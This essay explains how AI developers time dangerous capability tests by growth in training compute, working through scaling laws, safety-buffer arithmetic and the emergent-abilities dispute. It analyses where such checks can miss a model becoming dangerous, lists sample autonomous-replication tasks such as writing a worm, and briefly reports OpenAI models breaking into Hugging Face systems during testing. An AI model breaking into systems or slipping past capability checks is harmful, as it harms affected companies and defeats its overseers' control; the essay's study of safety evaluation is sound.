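# Scaling laws as a reason for timing dangerous capability assessments by training compute

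## Scaling laws, effective compute and dangerous capability assessments

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws for language models link training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to pretraining loss, the model's average error when predicting text it has not seen. This loss falls smoothly and slowly as compute grows. That regularity is the main support for timing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, by growth in compute, as some AI developers do. Anthropic (2023), for instance, committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to a new round of tests after every fourfold increase. The reasoning is that if each increase in compute brings a small and foreseeable improvement, a developer can leave a gap between rounds without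 much risk of a surprise.

### Loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, it processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average loss over a large sample of text held out of training. The average gives every token equal weight, whether it is a comma or part of a step in a chemical synthesis.

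*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives a simple approximation of training compute from the structure of the network. For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations.

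### The formula

One common form of the law, which OpenAI used to forecast the loss of GPT-4 before that model had finished training, is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the pretraining loss at that compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve and depends on the units of compute, the text and how it is split into tokens. The exponent b is negative and sets how fast the loss falls. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is not fully predictable. For example, even an ideal reader can't know the first word of a document before seeing it. The term aC^b is the reducible loss.

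Multiplying compute by a factor k multiplies the reducible loss by k^b, wherever on the curve the developer starts. Doubling compute therefore removes the same share of the reducible loss for a small model as for a very large one, so it makes sense to measure compute growth in factors (2x, 4x, 6x) rather than in operations.

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the exponent at about −0.05. Doubling compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a reduction of about 3%. Increasing compute fourfold reduces it by about 7%, and sixfold by about 9%. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times more compute.

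The paper also recommended using a tenfold larger compute budget to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. This advice was superseded by *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each for the same tenfold increase. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test they ran.

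There is a catch in the worked example. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a constant c, so in their version all of the loss is reducible and the 3%, 7% and 9% are shares of the total. Hoffmann and colleagues did include an irreducible term, and their constants imply an exponent of about −0.154 that applies to the reducible part alone. The percentages come out nearly three times as large:

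| Growth in compute | Reducible loss removed, exponent −0.05 | Reducible loss removed, exponent −0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3% | 10% |
| 4x | 7% | 19% |
| 6x | 9% | 24% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are shares of the reducible loss, which is much smaller than the total, so they don't indicate faster progress. For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a loss of about 1.92, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Quadrupling compute cuts the remaining 0.23 by 19%, or about 0.04, which is a little over 2% of the total. The Kaplan curve predicts a 7% cut in the total for the same step. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced the disagreement mainly to the earlier study's small models, its omission of the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and its lack of a constant for irreducible loss. The paper recommends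 including the constant, which seems right for large models, since a curve without one approaches zero loss.

The constant is hard to estimate, though. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, and a later re-analysis of their data put it at 1.82. *Skaling* (2026) traces much of the extrapolation error in such fits to this difficulty. Fitting the differences between pairs of runs, so that the constant cancels out, cut the error in far extrapolation from 2.46% to 0.79% on one set of runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. The uncorrected errors are as large as the gain that quadrupling compute would bring at Chinchilla's scale. A developer who forecasts only one increment ahead should have smaller errors, because the extrapolation is much shorter.

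The exponent isn't fixed either. In a survey of published fits, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds values close to 0.05 (ignoring the sign) in most studies that leave out the constant, across different datasets and training methods. But in its own experiments, two exponents described the data better than one, about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. If that pattern holds more widely, the familiar 0.05 may be an average over two phases, with loss falling more slowly in the later phase. Over a modest step in compute, the curves are still smooth and all predict a small improvement, though the predicted size differs.

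### Effective compute

A model's loss depends on how developers use training compute as well as on how much they use. The equal split between model size and training data works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, but many later models are trained on far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain these models on purpose to get a small model that is cheap to run, even though the same compute could have reduced the loss further.

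Training methods also improve from year to year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for such gains. It is roughly the compute an older recipe would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer doubles the operations in a training run and uses a new recipe that needs half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. Definitions differ in some details. Anthropic counted improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), while Ho and colleagues leave out anything that happens after pretraining. Google's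 *Frontier Safety Framework* combines model size, data, algorithms and compute into a single metric, and equates sixfold growth in effective compute with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the equal split, under which model size grows with the square root of compute.

Combining all of this into a single number loses information. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that a better method may help more at one scale than at another, but keeps effective compute as a useful abstraction and notes that major AI laboratories use it in planning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the rebalancing of model size and data that followed Hoffmann and colleagues. Part of that estimate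 rests on extrapolation, but it implies that the efficiency gain from an old recipe to a new one depends on the size of the training run at which they are compared. "4x effective compute" is therefore less exact than "4x compute".

### What an assessment involves

A dangerous capability assessment is a round of tests to find out whether a model could contribute to severe harm, plus the work needed to get the model's best performance. An early paper on the subject, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), listed deception, cyber offence and weapons design among the skills to test for, and warned that developers could produce them unintentionally.

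Dangerous capability assessments start with threat modelling. Specialists in a field such as biosecurity describe how an attack might unfold and which steps currently stop people from carrying it out. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can do a task, while a dangerous capability test has to measure how much that ability changes someone's path to causing harm.

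The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the leading developers, describes tests of increasing depth. The lightest compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, that may be enough. Otherwise, testers can examine a specific bottleneck. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, testers assess whether the model can help a novice complete laboratory protocols. The most demanding test simulates a large part of the threat from end to end. Novices attempt a sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

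At every level, a low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, giving the model tools, and fine-tuning. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail a test it is able to pass. Anthropic therefore set a strict rule in 2023 that a dangerous capability counted as present if extra work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it out. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could do that work too.

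Some of this testing could run almost continuously. A developer can track the loss throughout training with almost no effort, and an automated multiple-choice test takes little more. The same Anthropic policy allowed for staged testing, with a simple quiz first and deeper tests only if the model did well on it. But the quick tests are also the least informative. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for ways to cause harm, needs the specialists' time, and studies with human participants need recruitment and supervision. A partly trained model is also harder to assess because it has not been through the later stages of training, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Testing mid-run therefore means fine-tuning a copy of the model each time, and the developer can't be sure that this quick fine-tuning works as well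 as the full process.

Testing has become more expensive as models have advanced. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and larger security tests are becoming too expensive to run. One evaluation company, asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark, concluded that it would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Tests can also go wrong. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. A developer could fix several of these problems by being more generous to outside evaluators,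 but it could not so easily shorten a study with human volunteers or remove the need for fine-tuning.

Waiting until training is over to test a model also carries risks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed assessing models both during training and immediately afterwards, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, has since argued that a capable misaligned model could do harm before anyone releases it. So a developer has to choose when to test, and needs some reason to think that nothing important will happen between tests.

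### From average text to particular tasks

The scaling law offers those grounds only if it covers dangerous capabilities, but researchers have fitted it to average performance at predicting text. The curve carries over from one kind of text to another. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the original test set by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. But each loss is still an average over many tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from text on some hazardous procedure, and that a model improves so much on this text that the right token becomes almost three times as probable. The average loss falls by 0.00001, which is too little to see on the curve because a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by thousands of times as much.

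A dangerous capability assessment counts successes on particular tasks. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, for example, was a 50% success rate on a specified list of tasks. Models with lower loss tend to score better. Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher, averaged 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and those four could not have been predicted from the average.

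OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported the successful loss forecast, also said that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that researchers might one day find scaling laws that predict dangerous capabilities themselves from data, algorithms and compute. A rule that times assessments by compute needs either a law of that kind or a good reason to use the law for pretraining loss instead.

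## The argument for spacing assessments by compute

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three leading AI developers each published a rule that tied new rounds of dangerous capability tests to growth in effective compute. Their intervals ranged from 2x to 6x. None of them explained its choice or wrote out the argument from scaling laws in full, so a reader has to piece the argument together from the policies' definitions, footnotes and stated purpose.

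That purpose is clearest in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 proposal from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR wanted developers to keep their protective measures ahead of their models' capabilities. For instance, before a developer had a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would need security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. That security takes time to build, so a test that only detects the finished capability comes too late, and the developer needs an earlier warning.

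### Four versions of the rule

Anthropic explained in its 2023 policy that a model could overshoot the limit on dangerous capabilities before anyone noticed, because developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take a long time. So the company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also make the tests slightly too easy, so that a model would pass them before it became dangerous.

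A model reaches the warning level when it is capable enough to pass these tests, and the threshold of concern when it is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute between the two. It made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue while the tests ran. If a model passed the tests before the next set of safeguards was ready, the company would pause training. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

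Along with the compute rule, Anthropic committed to repeating the tests every three months, regardless of how much compute had been used, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also committed to having staff forecast, before each training run, what the model would be able to do and how likely it was to need the next level of safeguards. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and the company did not commit to acting on them.

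Google set both the interval between assessments and the buffer at a 6x increase in compute, and added an extra round for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its tests had to flag any model that might reach a critical capability before the next round.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has the shortest interval. The company promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no buffer, but it gave forecasts more weight than the other two companies did. A forecast that a model would reach "high" risk was enough to hold back its release, and OpenAI planned research on "scaling trends for dangerous capabilities" to support such forecasts. In one worked scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique, redo their scaling estimates,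 and project that cyber risk will reach the "critical" level within six months, once a new model finishes training. The company stops training that model until it has measures that would reduce the risk.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, relies on prediction most heavily of all. It calls for assessments at every 4x increase in training compute and at least every six months, but the developer also fits scaling laws to the results of dangerous capability tests, to see how scores change with training compute and elicitation effort. Before scaling up its leading model, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next increase in scale won't cross a threshold without the right safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer may continue training only as far as the case allows.

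| Document | Growth in effective compute | Time limit | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None stated | None stated |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x |
| METR template | 4x | 6 months | No fixed figure |

Some of the reasoning behind the numbers is easy to infer. A rule stated in multiples of compute suits the shape of the scaling law, and the cost of an assessment discourages very short intervals. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every 2x increase, so it presumably chose 4x partly because it thought its 2023 models were some way from causing a catastrophe. But these reasons would support 3x or 5x equally well, and METR describes many details of its template as illustrative or placeholders.

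### What a developer has to know in advance

All four rules seem to rest on the following argument. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and models with lower loss are generally more capable. Hazardous capabilities improve along with other capabilities, and models learn to do easier versions of a hazardous task before harder ones. A limited increase in compute therefore brings a limited increase in danger, so a developer that tests after each such increase will get a warning in time.

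Before a training run, a developer might know when the run will reach a given amount of compute, what the loss will be at that point, and what the model will then be able to do on hazardous tasks. Some of these are much harder to predict than others, and an assessment schedule doesn't need all three.

A developer can predict when a run will reach a given amount of compute mostly by arithmetic, because it knows how many chips it has and how fast they work. If a run will use 16 times the compute of the last assessed model, and the chips work at a steady pace, it will pass the 4x mark a quarter of the way through. Effective compute is harder to track because the developer also has to estimate how much a new training recipe adds to it. Still, the timing is the only thing that every version of the schedule requires the developer to know, because without it nobody can tell when the next assessment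 is due.

The developer can measure the loss as training goes on, so the schedule doesn't depend on a forecast of it. The schedule does need the scaling curve, to convert the measured loss into effective compute. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. In practice, the developer measures the new model's loss and finds the compute at which the old recipe's curve reaches the same loss. If that is four times the figure for the last assessed model, the next round of assessments is due.

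A developer with full knowledge of hazardous capability could predict, before a run, how well the model will do on a hazardous task at each level of compute. A schedule with a buffer requires less knowledge. The developer only has to know that reaching the threshold of concern takes at least a certain multiple of the compute needed to reach the warning level, and needn't know either amount. The METR template requires much more, since a safety case has to show what a model of a particular larger size will be unable to do. OpenAI needed similar forecasts to decide when a projected risk was high enough to stop training.

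But even this weaker requirement is about performance on tasks. The loss curve doesn't show how many 4x steps separate a model that completes half of a set of practice tasks from one that could carry out a real attack.

Anthropic had reason to be aware of this problem in 2023. The page of its policy that defines effective compute links to the scaling law paper by Kaplan and colleagues and to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues (2022). The second paper found that loss was predictable from scale but specific abilities were not. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could almost never do three-digit addition, but the largest version usually got it right. So the policy based its measure of progress on loss, while linking to evidence that the abilities it was meant to guard against might not improve as predictably.

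### How much error the schedule can absorb

The assessment interval and the buffer determine how much precision a schedule requires. Let k be the assessment interval, W the effective compute at which a model would first reach the warning level, and T the effective compute at which it would reach the threshold of concern. The true buffer is B = T/W.

In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below W. The model fails the tests, as it should, and the developer continues. The next assessment comes when effective compute has grown to k × W. The model is still below the threshold at that point only if

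k × W < T, or equivalently B > k

If assessments are spaced 4x apart in compute and the true buffer is 6x, the model at the second assessment has two thirds of the compute it would need to reach the threshold. The buffer is about 2.6 doublings and the interval uses two, which leaves about 0.6 of a doubling.

But the 6x figure is an estimate, and nobody can check it until a model has crossed both levels. If the true buffer is 5x, the model has 80% of the threshold compute at the second assessment. If it is 4x, the model reaches the threshold just as the testers begin work, and if it is 3x, the model has already crossed it. The scheme therefore works only if the estimate is too high by a factor of less than 6/4, or 1.5. This tolerance is the estimated buffer divided by the interval, so shortening the interval to 2x with the same 6x buffer would raise it to 3.

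Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a 9x increase in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute grows by 1.5x, the full tolerance, in a little over two months. The developer can therefore overestimate the time between a warning sign and the dangerous capability that follows it by only about two months of progress.

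In practice the tolerance is smaller, because the same slack has to cover the time that testing takes. Suppose the last assessed model was just below the warning level, the buffer between that level and the threshold is exactly 6x, and the developer starts a run that will use 16 times as much compute as that model over 100 days. For simplicity, assume the recipe hasn't changed and a partly trained model is as capable as a finished one with the same compute. The run passes the 4x mark on day 25, when the assessment is due, and the 6x mark between days 37 and 38. If training continues during the tests, the testers have about twelve days before the model reaches the threshold.

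A thorough assessment can easily take longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set a target of about a month for the tests and the decision that follows. A month into testing, the run in this example would be at nearly 9x. Partly trained models usually do somewhat worse than finished ones, which helps a little. A developer could also pause or slow the run, but Anthropic had made the buffer larger than the interval to avoid having to pause.

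Measuring effective compute by loss introduces another error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, a model trained with four times Chinchilla's compute has a reducible loss of about 0.19. If the fitted curve is off by 0.01 at that point (about half a percent of the total loss), the estimate of effective compute changes by a factor of about 1.4. A developer that reads 4x from the curve when the true figure is 5.6x has unknowingly used nearly all of a 6x buffer. Counting operations directly avoids this error, but the developer must then find another way to estimate the value of any change in the training recipe.

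If Google's 6x buffer is a best estimate, it leaves no room for error, because the company's interval between assessments is also 6x. A footnote suggests a stricter standard, describing tests that the company is "confident" a model will pass before it comes within 6x of a critical capability. That makes 6x a lower bound, so the allowance for error has to come from the design of the tests. To match Anthropic's 1.5x tolerance, testers would have to aim for a buffer of about 9x.

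Google's way of combining its two triggers also leaves a gap. The footnote puts the warning 6x in compute *or* three months of fine-tuning before the critical level, but a model could gain almost 6x in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning between two rounds. Unless the measure of effective compute fully captures the fine-tuning, the combined gain could exceed either allowance.

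OpenAI stated no buffer, so nobody can calculate a tolerance for it, but its risk levels could partly serve the same purpose. The company allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower, so signs of "high" risk could be treated as a warning of "critical" risk. With an assessment at every 2x increase in compute, this would work as long as the two levels were more than 2x apart. A 4x interval would require a gap of more than 4x, but only half as many assessments for the same growth in compute.

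### Building a buffer out of test scores

A developer states its buffer as an amount of compute but has to implement it by choosing test tasks. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sample test for autonomous replication, made up of five tasks that the company described as placeholders. In one, the model had to write a simple worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that could spread to undefended computers. In another, it had to exploit a security flaw to get free access to a copy of the company's own service. The final set was to consist of tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

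The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, on the grounds that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate quite easily. Anthropic said it required passes on only half of the tasks, a "conservative 50% threshold", to create the safety buffer.

Nothing in the policy connects that 50% with 6x. A model that passes half of the tasks might need two, six or fifty times as much effective compute to become dangerous. To find out, a developer would have to know how the pass rate rises with compute and what pass rate corresponds to real danger. The scaling laws in the METR template would help with the first. Without them, test designers can aim for 6x but can't check whether they have achieved it.

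Making the tests easier still would give an earlier warning and so a longer buffer, which leaves more room for error. But it would also risk false alarms, and METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without setting them off constantly. A false alarm is expensive for a company that has promised to pause training, and it makes the next alarm less convincing.

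Under Anthropic's plan, if a model passed the tests but analysis showed that the buffer had been longer than 6x, the company could write harder tests, update its policy and carry on. This is sensible if the analysis is right, but each revision moves the warning level closer to the threshold, and the company has to judge how much closer is safe without having seen a model cross it.

### The objection from the unknown gap

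Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticize the schedule on this point in *Declare and Justify*, which lists the assumptions on which safety testing depends. To guard against future models, they explain, a developer identifies precursor capabilities that it expects to appear before the dangerous ones, designs tasks to detect them, and stops when a model succeeds at those tasks. This works only if the precursors appear early enough, in both time and compute, for testers to catch them.

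Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting how large that gap in compute is, or whether it exists at all. The precursor and the dangerous capability could both depend on some third factor and appear together. A model could also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale. In the terms used above, B might be 1.2, and intervals of 4x or even 2x would be far too long.

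They also question whether the precursors are necessary. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. For many other pairs of skills, though, nobody can show that one has to come before the other. An AI system acting on its own might cause harm by a route that no human attacker would use, without needing the skills that the tests measure. Then no choice of interval would help, because the model could become dangerous without reaching the warning level.

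A defender of the schedule can reply that its other parts make it less dependent on any one estimate. With shorter intervals, a smaller gap is enough, and easier tests widen the gap. Calendar triggers limit how much progress can build up between rounds, even if the developer has misjudged effective compute. At 9x growth a year, effective compute grows by about 1.7x on average between tests three months apart, well inside a 4x interval. If a model overshoots, the developer can still lock it down before release.

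These improvements help with only some of the failures. Shorter intervals help if the gap is 3x but not if it is 1.2x. Easier tests help if capabilities build up gradually, but may not if one underlying factor controls performance on both easy and hard tasks. Calendar triggers work best when progress is steady. They protect much less against a single large training run, which can increase compute more than tenfold within three months and is the case where a developer most needs a compute trigger.

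The objection shows that the size of the gap is unknown, not that it is small. That is enough for Barnett and Thiergart, who want regulators to halt development whenever a developer can't justify its assumptions. A developer willing to accept some risk could ask how often, when models improved on similar tasks in the past, most of the improvement came within a single 4x step. The answer wouldn't guarantee anything about the next capability, but it could show whether a 6x buffer is usually generous or usually too short. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good record of forecasts would give some confidence, but they point out that none existed in 2024 and that there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one.

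Anthropic came to a similar view on the size of the buffer. It removed the 6x figure from its policy in October 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer a developer should require.

### From compute intervals to regular reports

The October 2024 policy kept the 4x interval but dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of waiting for the model to pass a warning test. The case had to include a forecast of how further training and better elicitation would change the test results before the next round. Without the buffer, the safety of a 4x interval depended heavily on this forecast. Anthropic described the forecasts as informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgments about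 risk.

Anthropic also changed how it measured effective compute. In 2023 it had given loss on a test set as an example measure. In 2024 it defined an increase in effective compute by performance on "relevant task(s)", and planned to track this on a mixture of data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. This measure is closer to the dangerous capabilities themselves, although Anthropic called it an open research question. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than 4x. This is a practical way to handle the worst case in the derivation above, provided that the tests are precise enough to identify such a model.

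Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six, saying the shorter period had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It measured the limit in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both the 4x interval and the six-month limit.

The fixed intervals were provisional. Google published its 6x rule in the first version of a framework that it called exploratory and expected to change substantially. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version in April of that year. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "Capabilities Reports", which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and "scalable evaluations".

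Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no compute interval. The company now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

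Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors carry on without similar safeguards. It gives no specific reason for dropping the 4x trigger, although it admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. At 9x growth a year, effective compute quadruples in seven to eight months, so a six-month limit would usually come first. The compute trigger mattered most for unusually large training runs, where it required a test before the run had finished. The new policy ties its extra analyses to the release or internal use of a model, and lets the company judge what counts as "significantly more capable".

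## How smooth loss can produce sharp gains on a task

The argument for scheduling assessments by training compute depends on a limited increase in compute bringing only a limited increase in danger. Pretraining loss improves gradually, but performance on a single task may not. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether some abilities appear all at once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

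*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, scores on an emergent ability stay near the level of random guessing and then climb well above it. GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for example, jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Google's LaMDA, a similar family of models, made the same jump at about 10^23, or five times as much compute.

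A flat curve can also mislead, because a larger model may still improve. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without the suggested changes. Its score jumped between a version trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations and one trained with ten times as many. That gap is wider than any assessment interval developers adopted, and we can't tell from this example whether the gain within it was sudden or gradual.

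Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the exact-match score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also created a jump on purpose by taking image networks that were improving smoothly and counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

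Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores looked random. But they considered the explanation incomplete, and later work supports them to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two sets of exam questions with three metrics, two of them continuous. All three began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Even a smooth metric may not be predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options.

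A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the results of training runs differing only in their random seed can fall into two separate groups. In those cases, the amount of compute doesn't determine whether a model has the ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors claimed only that some reported cases were mirages, not that emergence was impossible.

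Schaeffer suggested to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the result could ease worries about unpredictable abilities in larger models. It only partly eases them for someone scheduling assessments, because a new metric changes the graph but not the consequences of success or failure. An intruder whose exploit fails at the last step has not broken in, however good the earlier steps were. For harms like this, exact match is close to the right measure of danger, and the sharp curve is the relevant one. Other harms are more gradual. For instance, a skilled person might benefit from a mostly correct protocol because they could fix the rest.

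The smooth metric is still useful for forecasting if the developer knows how gains in it lead to complete success. This can happen in at least three ways, which give different amounts of warning.

### Many skills behind one average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how abrupt gains can coexist with smooth loss. They assume that a model learns in units, or "quanta", such as a fact or a small algorithm, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful units first, and usefulness follows a power law in which the kth unit helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

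Suppose that each unit, once learned, cuts the loss by the same amount on the text that needs it. The remaining reducible loss of a model with n units is then the sum of the contributions from the units it lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. The model learns each unit abruptly, but each unit affects only a small share of the text, so the many small drops in loss add up to what looks like a smooth power law.

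To test whether this could happen in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. Its loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

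Under this model, a network could learn many new units within one 4x assessment interval while its loss changed little. In one version, a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a unit, so a unit that is half as common takes twice as much data. Under the equal split between model size and data, twice the data means four times the compute. With α at 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues fitted to the Pythia family of open models, one 4x step would nearly double the number of units learned while reducible loss fell by only about 5%. The loss curve would show that the network had learned more, but not which units it had learned.

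The safety buffer in this model depends on how common the dangerous skill is in the training data relative to the skill that a warning test measures. If the tested skill is 2.5 times as common, the dangerous one appears after about 6x more compute. If the two are almost equally common, there is almost no buffer, which is the possibility Barnett and Thiergart raised.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes, which could mean that many units contribute to each prediction, or that there are no discrete units at all. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some apparent jumps could be noise. *Physics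 of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that their theoretical model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training, and proposes an alternative that seems to fit published results better.

If the quantization model is right, a developer could forecast when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text. But a hazardous task probably draws on many skills. If those skills vary widely in frequency, performance should improve gradually. If the task depends on one rare skill, or on several that are about equally rare, the model could go from failure to success within a single assessment interval.

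### Chains of steps

Sharp gains don't require sharp learning. Suppose a task has k steps, the model has the same chance e of making an error at each one, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the whole attempt. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)^k

The table applies this to a hypothetical task of 100 steps. Each 4x increase in compute halves the error rate in one scenario and cuts it by 19% in the other, which is the rate at which reducible loss falls under the constants fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues.

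| Compute | Error per step (halving) | Success on 100 steps | Error per step (falling 19%) | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 4x | 2.5% | 8% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 16x | 1.25% | 28% | 3.3% | 4% |
| 64x | 0.625% | 53% | 2.7% | 7% |

In the first scenario, the model goes from a success rate that made the task look impossible to completing it more often than not within three assessment intervals. In the second, success remains unlikely throughout. A developer can't tell from the scaling law for pretraining loss which scenario applies.

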